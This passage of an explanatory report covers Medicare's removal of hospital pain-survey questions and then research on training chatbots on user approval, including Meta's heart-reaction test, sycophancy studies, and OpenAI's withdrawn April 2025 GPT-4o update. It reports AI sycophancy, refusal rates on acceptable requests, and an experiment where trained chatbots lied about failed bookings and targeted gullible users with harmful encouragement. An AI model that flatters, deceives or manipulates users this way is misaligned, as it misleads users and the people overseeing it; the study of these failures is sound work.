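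Congress settled the timing in October 2018, when it enacted the SUPPORT for Patients and Communities Act, a large bipartisan opioid law. HFMA's *HCAHPS Changes Coming in Opioid Bill* (2018) reported that Section 6104 barred CMS from using hospital survey answers about pain communication from 2018 or 2019 on Hospital Compare, the website where it published hospitals' scores.

Section 6104 still allows surveys from January 2020 onwards to include questions about how staff communicate with patients about pain, if the questions take into account whether staff told patients about the risks of opioids and about other treatments. CMS could have written questions that met this condition, but it chose to have none.

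CMS's final *Medicare Program* (2018), published that November, removed the questions starting with patients discharged in October 2019, more than two years earlier than CMS had proposed. CMS also dropped its plan to publish the answers. When a member of the public asked for an even earlier date, CMS replied that this would not be feasible. Thousands of hospitals and their survey firms had to change their questionnaires, and CMS's *HCAHPS Update Training* (2019) instructed them to use the 32-question version for patients discharged up to September 30 and a 29-question version after that. Both versions would be in use for the rest of the year because hospitals have weeks after discharge to contact a patient.

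In its announcement, CMS (2018) cited the commission's recommendation, the new law and a wish to avoid encouraging overprescribing. In a later filing, CMS conceded that the new questions were about communication rather than pain control but wrote that they "still could potentially impose pressure on hospital staff to prescribe more opioids". The Society of Hospital Medicine's *Comments on the 2019 Outpatient Prospective Payment System* supported full removal and referred to pressure that was "real or perceived".

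If asking patients how often nurses talked about pain encouraged opioid prescribing, it probably did so indirectly. Patients who were happy with a drug may have remembered the rest of their care more favorably, including those conversations. That may well happen, but it would also affect answers about nurses' courtesy and the hospital as a whole, and CMS kept those questions and continued to pay hospitals based on the scores. The same reasoning would be an argument against basing payments on any patient survey.

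Doctors' bonuses are a better argument for removing the pain questions. CMS had admitted that it couldn't stop hospitals from grading their own doctors with its survey. As long as the survey included a pain question, a hospital could base bonuses on the answers, even if Medicare neither based payments on the score nor published it. Removing the question at least meant that the national survey no longer produced a pain score for hospitals to use.

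CMS still lets hospitals add their own questions to the survey, including questions about pain. PRC, a company that runs patient surveys, told its clients that CMS strongly recommended against adding pain questions but did not prohibit them.

CMS has not restored the pain questions. The survey hospitals have used since January 2025 has 32 questions again, but the new ones cover topics such as rest and how well staff worked together.

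### What patients in pain lost

The objection from the patients' side is that the survey existed to record their experience, and pain is a large part of it. CMS had made this case itself in the webinar, explaining that it included pain because patients and their advocates raised it while the agency was designing the survey, and because nearly three-quarters of inpatients reported needing pain medicine.

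The theory of credence goods strengthens the objection, because patients judge undertreatment much better than overtreatment. No one is better placed to report untreated pain than the patients who feel it. The old question about pain control was therefore quite good at detecting undertreated pain but unreliable for detecting overprescribing.

The national pain scores disappeared just as undertreated pain was becoming more likely. Between 2016 and 2018, federal guidelines and state limits pushed doctors to prescribe fewer opioids. The results from hip surgery in New York suggest that many patients would have been no worse off, but others may have suffered. Without national scores after 2017, it is difficult to know how many did, or whether some groups fared worse than others.

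The doctors' groups could reply that addiction is often permanent, unlike most untreated pain, and that a hospital can find out whether its patients are in pain by asking them at the bedside, as nurses routinely do. But a bedside record helps with one patient's care and doesn't let anyone compare hospitals, an ability CMS had said in 2016 it wanted to preserve.

In 2019, CMS proposed removing a question from its home health survey that asked patients whether they and their provider had talked about pain. PRC noted that this would have made the survey consistent with the hospital one. After reading public comments, CMS kept the question. The subject was almost identical to the one CMS had just judged too risky to ask hospital patients about, so the different decisions probably had more to do with who complained, and with the law, than with evidence about the questions.

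### Wording, payment, publication and collection

CMS gave up its uses of the pain answers in this order:

| From | CMS stopped | CMS continued |
|---|---|---|
| October 2017 | Counting pain toward payment | Asking about pain control and publishing the scores |
| January 2018 | Asking about pain control | Asking about communication and publishing the older scores |
| July 2018 | Publishing pain scores | Asking about communication |
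| October 2019 | Asking about pain | Sending hospitals confidential scores from earlier answers |
| October 2020 | Sending the confidential scores | Nothing |

Medicare withdrew the confidential scores last. NRC Health's *CAHPS Insider November 2019* (2019), a survey company's newsletter, told hospitals that they would keep receiving their own results, with state and national averages for comparison, until the reports for July 2020. Congress had barred these results from the public website, so patients could no longer see them, but managers could still use them to put pressure on doctors.

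Each of these changes addresses a different fault. New wording helps if patients or doctors misread a question, or if the question rewards the wrong behaviour, as "everything they could" did, but it doesn't fix a bonus that is too large. Ending the payment removes the agency's financial incentive but not any that a hospital sets with its own money. Ending publication removes the pressure of a public ranking, along with information that patients might use to choose a hospital. Only ending collection takes the national figures away from everybody, including the researchers who might have found out whether the complaint was true.

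The order of the changes also affects how much researchers can learn from them. New prescribing guidelines had already made it hard to isolate the effect of ending payments tied to pain scores. CMS made it harder by replacing the pain questions three months after the first payments that excluded them, which left researchers with no continuous pain score to compare with the prescribing data.

CMS could also have kept the pain score and added a measure of risky prescribing. Its November 2016 fact sheet described a measure in development for outpatient care that would track patients with overlapping opioid prescriptions or with prescriptions for both an opioid and a benzodiazepine (a sedative that makes an overdose more likely). A hospital graded on both pain control and risky prescribing would gain less by improving one score while worsening the other. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model suggests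 this remedy when a payment covers only part of the job. However, the remedy requires a good measure of the harm, and CMS did not yet have one for drugs given during a hospital stay.

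## Controlled experiments on AI and user approval

An AI developer can run an experiment that Medicare couldn't by training the same chatbot several times, changing only how much user approval counts, and assigning users to the versions at random. Meta did this with heart reactions as the measure of approval. The results, which Han and colleagues published in 2025, are probably still the most direct evidence of what happens when a developer rewards real users' approval.

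### Meta's test of heart reactions

Meta had picked hearts partly because they predicted retention, but that link is weaker than it sounds. If 30% of new users normally stay, 8% higher odds raise the share to only about 31.6%. That increase is associated with hearts on an extra 10 percentage points of first-day messages, far more than most people send. Users who send hearts might also have stayed anyway.

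The team compared three versions of a Llama 3 chatbot that differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. In the live test, each version answered at least a million prompts. The rows on helpfulness, unsafe answers and refusals come from separate tests on fixed sets of prompts.

| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts from users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
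| Unsafe answers | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Users gave about 1,000 hearts per million prompts without the new reward, 1,097 when its weight was 0.1 and 1,280 when it was 0.3. The 95% confidence interval for the smaller increase is 0.7% to 18.7%, barely excluding zero, and for the larger it is about 19% to 37%. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because Han and colleagues randomized users but treated every prompt as independent, and one enthusiastic user can send many prompts and hearts.

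The reward model's score rose by 18% and 33%, more than the actual hearts did. Goodhart's law predicts such a gap, although the two were measured on different prompts.

Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The answers became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, but hardly changed in length. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without them. The repeated goodbyes appeared only at a weight of 0.3, but the share of messages containing "bye" had already nearly tripled at 0.1. A reviewer who read a few conversations could easily have missed the start of the problem.

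### Why helpfulness and safety fell

Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 4% at the lower weight and 16% at the higher one. Percentages of a reward score don't mean much, because its zero point is arbitrary. The team trained the helpfulness model with a standard formula that turns the difference *d* between two answers' scores into the probability that a rater prefers the higher-scoring one:

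*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*))

If the published averages are on that scale, the gap of 0.25 between the first and last versions means that raters would prefer the first version's answer to the last version's about 56% of the time. They would prefer it to the middle version's about 52% of the time. Most users wouldn't notice such a small difference in a single conversation, but it would add up over millions of conversations.

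Hearts in particular may not have caused the loss. Giving them a weight of 0.3, alongside the existing 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, cut helpfulness from 70% of the total weight to 54%. An extra reward for something unrelated, such as good spelling, might have done similar damage. Han and colleagues found that predicted hearts and helpfulness generally rose and fell together, and they blame the loss on a limited optimization budget. This is the competition between tasks that Holmstrom and Milgrom described, except that Meta was still rewarding the task that suffered. A fourth version with an unrelated reward would have helped to separate the two explanations.

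The reward model gave low scores to valid refusals, which is a more specific reason to suspect that optimizing for hearts makes a chatbot less safe. The team tried to remove the examples behind these scores from the training data with a safety classifier, but this helped very little, so they kept the data and relied on the separate safety reward. Unsafe answers then rose by 1.4 percentage points when hearts had a weight of 0.1, but didn't rise further at 0.3. Han and colleagues also give no margin of error, so this is fairly weak evidence that more weight on hearts makes a chatbot less safe.

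The live test also can't show whether users were better off. Hearts were the training target, so the increase mainly shows that the training worked. Han and colleagues published no live results on accuracy, well-being or retention. If hearts caused retention at the rate implied by the correlation between the two, the 28% increase in hearts (0.028 percentage points) would raise the odds of staying by about 0.02%. The true effect could be larger if many users liked the new version without pressing anything.

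One proposal is to reward heart reactions only when the helpfulness score is already high. Training would then reward a goodbye at the natural end of a chat but not in reply to an unclear question.

### Whether raters reward agreement or truth

Meta's hearts mostly rewarded a cheerful tone. Two years earlier, researchers at Anthropic, which develops the chatbot Claude, had studied whether approval also rewards agreement with a user's mistakes. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) began by showing that five chatbots of the time were sycophantic. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

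They then looked for a cause in 15,000 pairs of answers from a dataset that Anthropic had used for training. In each pair, a person had picked the more helpful answer. These raters were chatting with the models themselves, which makes them more like ordinary users than raters who judge other people's conversations. GPT-4 labeled how the two answers differed on 23 features, including truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's views. Sharma and colleagues fitted this formula to the choices:

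*P*(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*α*₁*φ*₁ + *α*₂*φ*₂ + …)))

Each *φ* is 1 if answer A has more of a feature, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they are equal. Each *α* is the weight that raters seem to give the feature. Agreement with the user was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer raters preferred, but they also favored truthfulness. No single feature changed the probability that raters preferred an answer by more than about 6 percentage points.

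Suppose, for illustration, that agreement and truthfulness each have a weight of 0.2. A true answer that agrees with the user beats a false one that disagrees about 60% of the time. But when the user is mistaken, a true answer has to disagree, and it has only a 50% chance of beating a false one that agrees. Training on such data would therefore improve accuracy only when users are right.

These weights are correlations, and GPT-4's labels may have missed other reasons why an answer won. Sharma and colleagues therefore tested the preference more directly with 266 common misconceptions. For each, they compared a persuasive answer that agreed with the user against a bare correction and a correction that explained the mistake. The reward model used for Claude 2 scored the agreeing answer above the bare correction 95% of the time. The correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the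 agreeing answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it still lost 45% of the time.

Human raters had no internet access, and they had no pride at stake because they didn't hold the false beliefs themselves. They also tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. This fits the theory of credence goods. The importance of an explanation also recalls doctors who refuse a request but deal with the patient's concern. The test was severe, however, because the team chose each answer that agreed with a misconception as the most convincing of 4,096 attempts.

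Optimizing against Claude 2's reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. When Sharma and colleagues generated up to 32 answers and kept the one with the highest score, the chatbot was less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake. But during reinforcement learning, it became more likely to repeat mistakes and to praise whatever the user liked. The chatbot was already somewhat sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed.

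### Why reward models differ

The details of the reward model can reverse the result. In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) asked chatbots to comment on poems and varied whether the user claimed to like them. Compared with its neutral comments, Starling-LM, an open model, was more positive about 70% of the poems when the user liked them and 7% when the user didn't. But it was only slightly more sycophantic than OpenChat-3.5, the model its developers had started from. Using the Starling reward model to pick OpenChat's highest-scoring answers reduced sycophancy.

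The Starling result is limited evidence about optimizing for human approval, because Starling's developers trained its reward model entirely on AI-generated preferences and used no human approval directly. When Papadatos and Freedman repeated the test with UltraRM, whose training data included human preferences, sycophancy increased as they applied stronger selection. Human ratings may explain the difference, but UltraRM is also nearly twice as large, and they tested only comments on poems.

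They also tried a remedy. Using about 400 labeled examples, they trained a small classifier to detect sycophancy from the reward model's internal activity. They then subtracted its score *S* from the original reward *R*:

adjusted reward = *R* − *λS*

Here *λ* sets the size of the penalty. Choosing answers by the adjusted reward reduced sycophancy with both reward models. A developer could therefore keep a reward based on approval but make it favor flattery less. But Papadatos and Freedman selected from at most 32 pre-generated answers. Full training optimizes the reward much more strongly, and a model might learn kinds of flattery that the classifier doesn't detect.

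### Training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when some users approve of answers that harm them. They had a small Llama 3 model that already had safety training talk with users simulated by other language models. After each round, they trained the model on the conversations with the best and worst ratings.

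Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the booking tool failed when the chatbot tried to book a trip, and users gave poor ratings if they heard about the failure. The trained chatbot told them the booking had gone through. In another setting, modelled on therapy, users wanted encouragement to take drugs, steal or become violent, and the chatbot learned to give it.

Williams and colleagues then changed the therapy experiment so that only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot could see a short description of each user, and the descriptions of this 2% portrayed them as gullible or too dependent on it. After training, it gave them harmful encouragement and gave everyone else proper advice. The result also held when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility, so the chatbot could pick up on other cues.

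Harm this concentrated is hard to detect. The chatbot scored no worse than the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, which contained none of the cues it had learned. An A/B test of average satisfaction would probably have shown an improvement, for the same reason as in the 100-conversation example.

The remedies worked poorly. Mixing in ordinary safety training, even as 75% of the data, improved the safety test scores but barely changed how the chatbot treated susceptible users. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations did better in some settings. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the lies, but the chatbot began talking users out of the trip instead, which an output rule against false statements would not have covered. For example, it raised doubts about the weather in New York.

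The experiment's weakness is that the researchers wrote the instructions that made simulated users reward bad answers, so it shows what training can do if such users exist but not how many there are. Williams and colleagues reply that even a tiny minority of such users is enough, and it is hard to believe that no real user would reward bad advice. They admit that one of their settings, in which users who try something risky always enjoy it, was unrealistic.

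Real ratings are also much scarcer. If 2% of users are susceptible and rate 2% of their conversations, only one conversation in 2,500 would carry the harmful signal. That could be too few for a small developer's model to learn the pattern, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would collect 40,000 examples daily. A commercial developer would normally also reward helpfulness and safety, as Meta did, which might weaken the effect.

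Larger models seem to behave this way too, since Williams and colleagues got similar results from Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters. They didn't run the experiment with real users, because repeatedly releasing such a chatbot would be expensive and, in these settings, possibly unethical. They point instead to a study by Wen and colleagues, also from 2024, in which training on human ratings led models to mislead the raters about factual and coding questions.

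### How flattery affects people

Most research on chatbot sycophancy measured what chatbots wrote, not how people perceived it. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues criticized the field for ignoring human perception and counted five definitions of sycophancy. Several teams have since run randomized experiments on people. They instructed a chatbot to flatter users instead of training it on user approval, so their results concern the effects of flattery, whatever its cause, and can't show how much flattery a given feedback signal would produce.

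The best-known study is *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*. The team first compared 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, with human advisers and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often.

That figure appears to be a gap in percentage points. On general requests for advice, humans endorsed the user's action in 39% of answers and the models did so in about 87% on average, a gap of 48 points. The second comparison used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers picked only posts whose authors the forum had judged to be in the wrong, so the human rate of siding with the poster was zero by design. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

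On 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the average endorsement rate was 47%, excluding answers that didn't clearly take a side. For a typical model, only about 1,430 answers counted, so it explicitly endorsed roughly one statement in ten. In a preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that the findings held up when they counted implicit endorsements too. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not describe current chatbots.

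The experiments on people compared a flattering chatbot with one that disapproved of what the user had done. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how right they were and how willing they were to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The table gives the effect of flattery in points.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
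| Imagined conflict, new participants | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Participant's own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

The live chat was the closest to normal use and had the smallest effects. People know much more about their own quarrels than about one they have just read about in a paragraph, so a chatbot's opinion may influence them less. In the imagined conflicts, participants also wrote a message to the other person. Half of those who had read the flattering reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest.

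Participants nonetheless rated the quality of the flattering answers 9% to 15% higher, and in the live chat they were 13% more willing to use the chatbot again. A developer who trained a model on those ratings would have rewarded the answers that made people less willing to apologize.

### Critics and neutral comparisons

In a letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Meng (2026) accepted that the experiments showed cause and effect but doubted that their human baseline, popular online comments, represents how people talk to each other. Simanaitis (2026), in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, quotes Meng's point that humans "are also likely to behave sycophantically".

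In their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and her co-authors agreed that no single baseline is right, because people use chatbots as advisers, editors and neutral judges, sometimes all at once. They had used strangers with no stake in the conflict as the baseline because many users expect a neutral opinion. Their results were similar with paid online workers, but they don't know how friends would compare.

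The study's lack of a neutral chatbot is a more serious problem. The researchers told the comparison model to be critical, as Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* notes. In the live chat, participants rated their own rightness at about 5.2 after flattery and 4.2 after criticism. If they would have said 5.0 without advice, flattery raised the rating by only 0.2 and criticism lowered it by 0.8. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge the gap. They had tried neutral answers, but participants often read them as approval.

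There is also no way to know who was right in the conflicts discussed in the live chats. The team deliberately asked about ambiguous, fairly minor conflicts, and some participants may have had nothing to apologize for. The team measured intentions a few minutes after the chats, so the results can't show whether anyone apologized or whether the effect lasted until the next day.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, addressed some of these problems. They used a second model to strip validating language from their neutral chatbot's answers. In an experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the flattering chatbot did not make participants blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral one did.

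This result suggests that criticism may account for part of the effect in *Science*. It isn't a failed replication, because blaming someone else and thinking yourself right can change independently.

The same team also ran a three-week experiment with 1,364 Americans. Three groups had 12 conversations about personal problems with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, and a fourth group had none. By the end, the group with the flattering chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. The flattering chatbot's users were also closer to preferring it over friends and family as a source of advice, but they spent no less time with other people.

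These effects are small, and the team had listed social satisfaction as an exploratory measure before the study began. The flattering and neutral groups did not differ significantly on three of the four main outcomes, which were how well participants felt other people understood them, how humble they were about their own opinions, and whether they thought themselves better than average. Three weeks may be too short for these outcomes to change. The chatbots also stored no memory of past conversations, unlike commercial ones that do. But the researchers chose topics where the user was considering something unwise, so flattery may have a smaller effect in everyday requests.

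Another experiment supports the finding that people like flattery. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 participants try all three styles without labels and pick the one they would most want to keep talking to. The flattering chatbot won 54.6% of the votes, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Almost half of the participants preferred a different style, yet a developer who trained a single model on these votes would push everyone's chatbot toward flattery.

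Politics is the other subject researchers have tested. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 people. According to Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*, participants said what they thought about gun control and how certain they were before the researchers randomly assigned them to groups. The team concluded that people prefer sycophantic chatbots, fail to notice the bias, and may become more extreme and overconfident as a result.

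PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* takes its headline from another of these results, which the three-week experiment did not reproduce. This may be because political arguments flatter people's intelligence more than advice about a friendship does, or it may be due to chance.

### Whether users can discount flattery

Flattery would do little harm if people discounted it. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, give the example of asking a chatbot either whether movies are getting longer or whether they are getting shorter. The chatbot is likely to agree in both cases, so the user learns almost nothing from its agreement.

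If you underestimate how often a chatbot agrees with false claims, you will give its agreement too much weight. As a hypothetical example, suppose you think a claim has a 50% chance of being true, and the chatbot agrees with 95% of true claims and 80% of false ones. Its agreement should raise your estimate only to 54%. If you wrongly believe that it agrees with just 20% of false claims, you will raise your estimate to 83%.

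People do seem to mistake flattery for objectivity. In the *Science* experiments, participants often described flattering chatbots as objective or fair, and flattery had more effect on those who thought the adviser was objective. Participants trusted a reply less when they believed it came from an AI rather than a human, but this belief made no significant difference to the reply's effect on their judgment.

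A friendly tone did not affect participants' judgments either, which is mildly reassuring about Meta's friendly chatbot. But the comparison kept the advice the same, and training can change both tone and content. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a 2026 *Nature* paper by three members of the same team, which reports that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

Legislators have considered warning labels as a remedy. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 2,610 people who discussed a real conflict with a flattering chatbot. Some saw no label, and others saw a banner throughout the chat. The mildest banner, which said only that the chatbot was an AI, had no detectable effect. A stronger one warned that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong, and the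 strongest added that this can damage relationships and well-being.

Both of the stronger labels reduced trust in the chatbot and willingness to use it again by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations. Neither significantly changed how right participants thought they were or how willing they were to make amends. So a label might slightly reduce how often people return to a flattering chatbot without protecting them while they use it.

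The labels may still have helped a little. Before the study, the team set 0.15 standard deviations as the smallest effect worth detecting. For the label that warned only about agreement, the 95% confidence interval for participants' belief in being right runs from a fall of 0.19 to a rise of 0.03, which doesn't rule out a benefit of that size. Every participant also talked to a flattering chatbot, so the experiment can't measure the influence that the labels were meant to remove.

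## What deployed chatbots have shown

Experiments can isolate the effect of rewarding approval, but most are short and some use invented users. Commercial chatbots have hundreds of millions of real users, some of whom talk to them for hours a day. The best-documented commercial case is an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that OpenAI released in late April 2025 and withdrew within days.

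### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's teams usually test many small changes to a model's training separately, then combine them into one update. The April update combined changes to how the model used feedback, memory and fresher data. The feedback change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users.

OpenAI then ran its usual checks. Tests on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the staff who try out each new model by hand felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, even though its published rules for model behaviour discourage it. The company followed its users' ratings over its testers' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

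*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers had built many versions of the ChatGPT update, selected the handful with the best intelligence and safety scores, and tested those on users. Users preferred the answers of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

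The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy and some were more concerned about tone and style. Employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found HH too eager to validate users and keep them talking, and had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If the employees are right, OpenAI released the model even though it knew what the problem was.

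The release began on April 24 and finished the next day. Users soon complained about absurd flattery. When one jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes a more worrying report, in which a user claimed they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT said it was proud of the user for speaking their truth.

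On Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

### Why the A/B test did not catch the problem

Training on user approval probably made the model more flattering. The A/B test of user approval before release then failed to catch the problem and favoured the flattering model, which is unsurprising because the test rewarded much the same thing as the training.

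Suppose approval is the sum of usefulness and flattery, and an update lowers usefulness by 1 point and raises flattery by 3. Approval rises by 2 points, so both training on approval and an A/B test of approval would favour the update. Testing it on ten times as many users would only measure the 2-point gain more precisely. A release test adds protection when it measures something the training signal misses, as a test for sycophancy would.

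But user feedback also helped expose the problem. OpenAI reviewed the feedback over the weekend, and people who complained in public could explain what they disliked, which isn't possible with a thumbs-down.

It is less clear why people liked the model in the A/B test but complained about it days later. The loudest critics may not have been typical users. OpenAI, as quoted by Georgetown Law, said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and neglected how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. People may well enjoy flattery at first and tire of it after several conversations, but OpenAI gave no figures to support this.

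### Several changes at once

Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs ratings. The company initially assessed that each of the changes may have contributed, and that they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Aidan McLaughlin, who worked on the model's design, also blamed the system prompt used at launch. Employees gave Hill and Valentino-DeVries a simpler explanation, that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked.

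OpenAI says each of the three changes had looked beneficial by itself. This is weak evidence that any of them was harmless, because the company wasn't testing for sycophancy. To separate their effects, it would have to train eight versions of the model, one for each combination of changes, and measure sycophancy in each. Meta's live test, which varied only the weight on heart reactions, is much better evidence about a single feedback signal.

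The thumbs ratings can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o was already sycophantic. OpenAI had earlier trained it on users' head-to-head choices, a method staff called "local user preference optimization". According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by ziyunli in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, prerelease versions that relied heavily on user signals improved little on internal tests of science or reasoning. People still liked the model, and staff credited it with big jumps in daily users, according to a later Journal article republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima.

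The rollback didn't remove this older training. OpenAI went back to a version from late March that Altman had described as too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company didn't go back any further because it wanted to keep that version's gains in math, science and coding.

### What OpenAI promised

In OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the rollback, the company promised to refine its training and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy. In its longer account of May 2, OpenAI made more specific commitments:

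- It would add tests for sycophancy to its release process.
- It would treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests looked good.
- It would give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

Most of these commitments concern the decision to release a model. None rules out thumbs ratings as a reward signal, which OpenAI still described as often useful. Three months later, OpenAI said in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it had "changed how we use feedback" and was working on measures of long-term usefulness. It didn't say what the change was. It could have removed the thumbs reward, halved its weight or paired it with a penalty for flattery, and each would have a different effect.

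Just before that statement, Georgetown Law published a brief noting that OpenAI had released only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for independent verification of them. Former chief technologists of two US regulators, the Federal Trade Commission and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, helped write the brief.

### What developers say they optimize for

In its August 2025 statement, OpenAI also said that it did not measure success by time spent or clicks. It said it cared more about whether users had done what they came to do, and suggested that less time in the product was often a sign of success. But it did track whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, and took their return as evidence that ChatGPT was useful.

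Time spent and return visits can move in opposite directions. A person who asks one quick question every day spends less time on ChatGPT than someone who talks to it for three hours every Sunday, but returns seven times as often. A developer could stop optimizing for time spent and still optimize for return visits, one of the measures on which HH had done well.

In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the newer, safer model wasn't connecting with users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that an accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year. A target like this gives managers a reason to choose whichever version of a model brings more people back, though it isn't a reward signal and a company can also meet it with faster answers or better image tools.

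The clearest stated limit came from OpenAI in January 2026, when it was about to test advertising. *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) says "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT" and promises to put users' trust and experience ahead of revenue. It mentions neither return visits nor thumbs ratings. A commentary in Advisor Perspectives (2026) argued that the pledge would be hard to keep and hard to measure, noting that when Meta reported an 8% rise in engagement in 2025, its advertising revenue rose by 22%. Other things also affect advertising revenue, but any link between engagement and revenue gives a company that sells ads a motive to increase use.

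Heavy use may itself be a concern. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and asked 981 people to use it daily for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Unhappy people may use ChatGPT more, so this doesn't prove that heavy use harms them, but developers still can't treat rising use as evidence that people are better off.

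OpenAI also tried to retire GPT-4o in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, but restored it for paying subscribers after a backlash from users who liked the old model. That autumn, Altman said that some users really loved the model and that it was causing others harm. OpenAI retired it in February 2026, when about 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chatted with it each day. People briefed on the decision told the Journal that the company had found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain.

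Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI took account of those users' liking for GPT-4o's warmth when it developed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that people can now choose a friendly style or adjust the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm. Unlike training on everyone's ratings, letting each user choose a tone keeps people who like a warm chatbot from imposing it on everyone else. But it wouldn't protect a user who picks the friendly setting and then needs to hear that a plan is dangerous.

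Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy by 2022, well before OpenAI added one to its release process. Anthropic has also published advice for users that includes six warning signs of sycophancy, such as a long conversation or a request for validation. Both are useful, but outsiders cannot learn from either which feedback signals Anthropic trains on.

### Measured results since the update

OpenAI later used A/B tests to measure sycophancy, which its April test had missed. *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence*, a page on the benchmark-compiling site Wizwand, lists preliminary figures from these later tests for GPT-5's main model. Sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

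The figures are encouraging but leave out the starting rate. A 69% reduction could mean a fall from 10% of answers to about 3%, or from 1% to about 0.3%. The figures also depend on how OpenAI defines sycophancy, and an automated grader may miss subtle flattery.

OpenAI released another update in October 2025, after working with more than 170 mental health experts. In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company says that this reduced unsatisfactory responses to people in distress by 65% to 80%. The addendum also introduced a test for emotional reliance on the chatbot. (A system card is the safety report that a developer publishes with a model.)

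Outside tests had similar results. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates technology for families, worked with Stanford psychiatrists to compare GPT-5 with GPT-4o. They found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems but unable to detect harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. Researchers at MIT found that GPT-5 handled simulated crises much better than its predecessor but still struggled when users said they felt addicted to chatbots.

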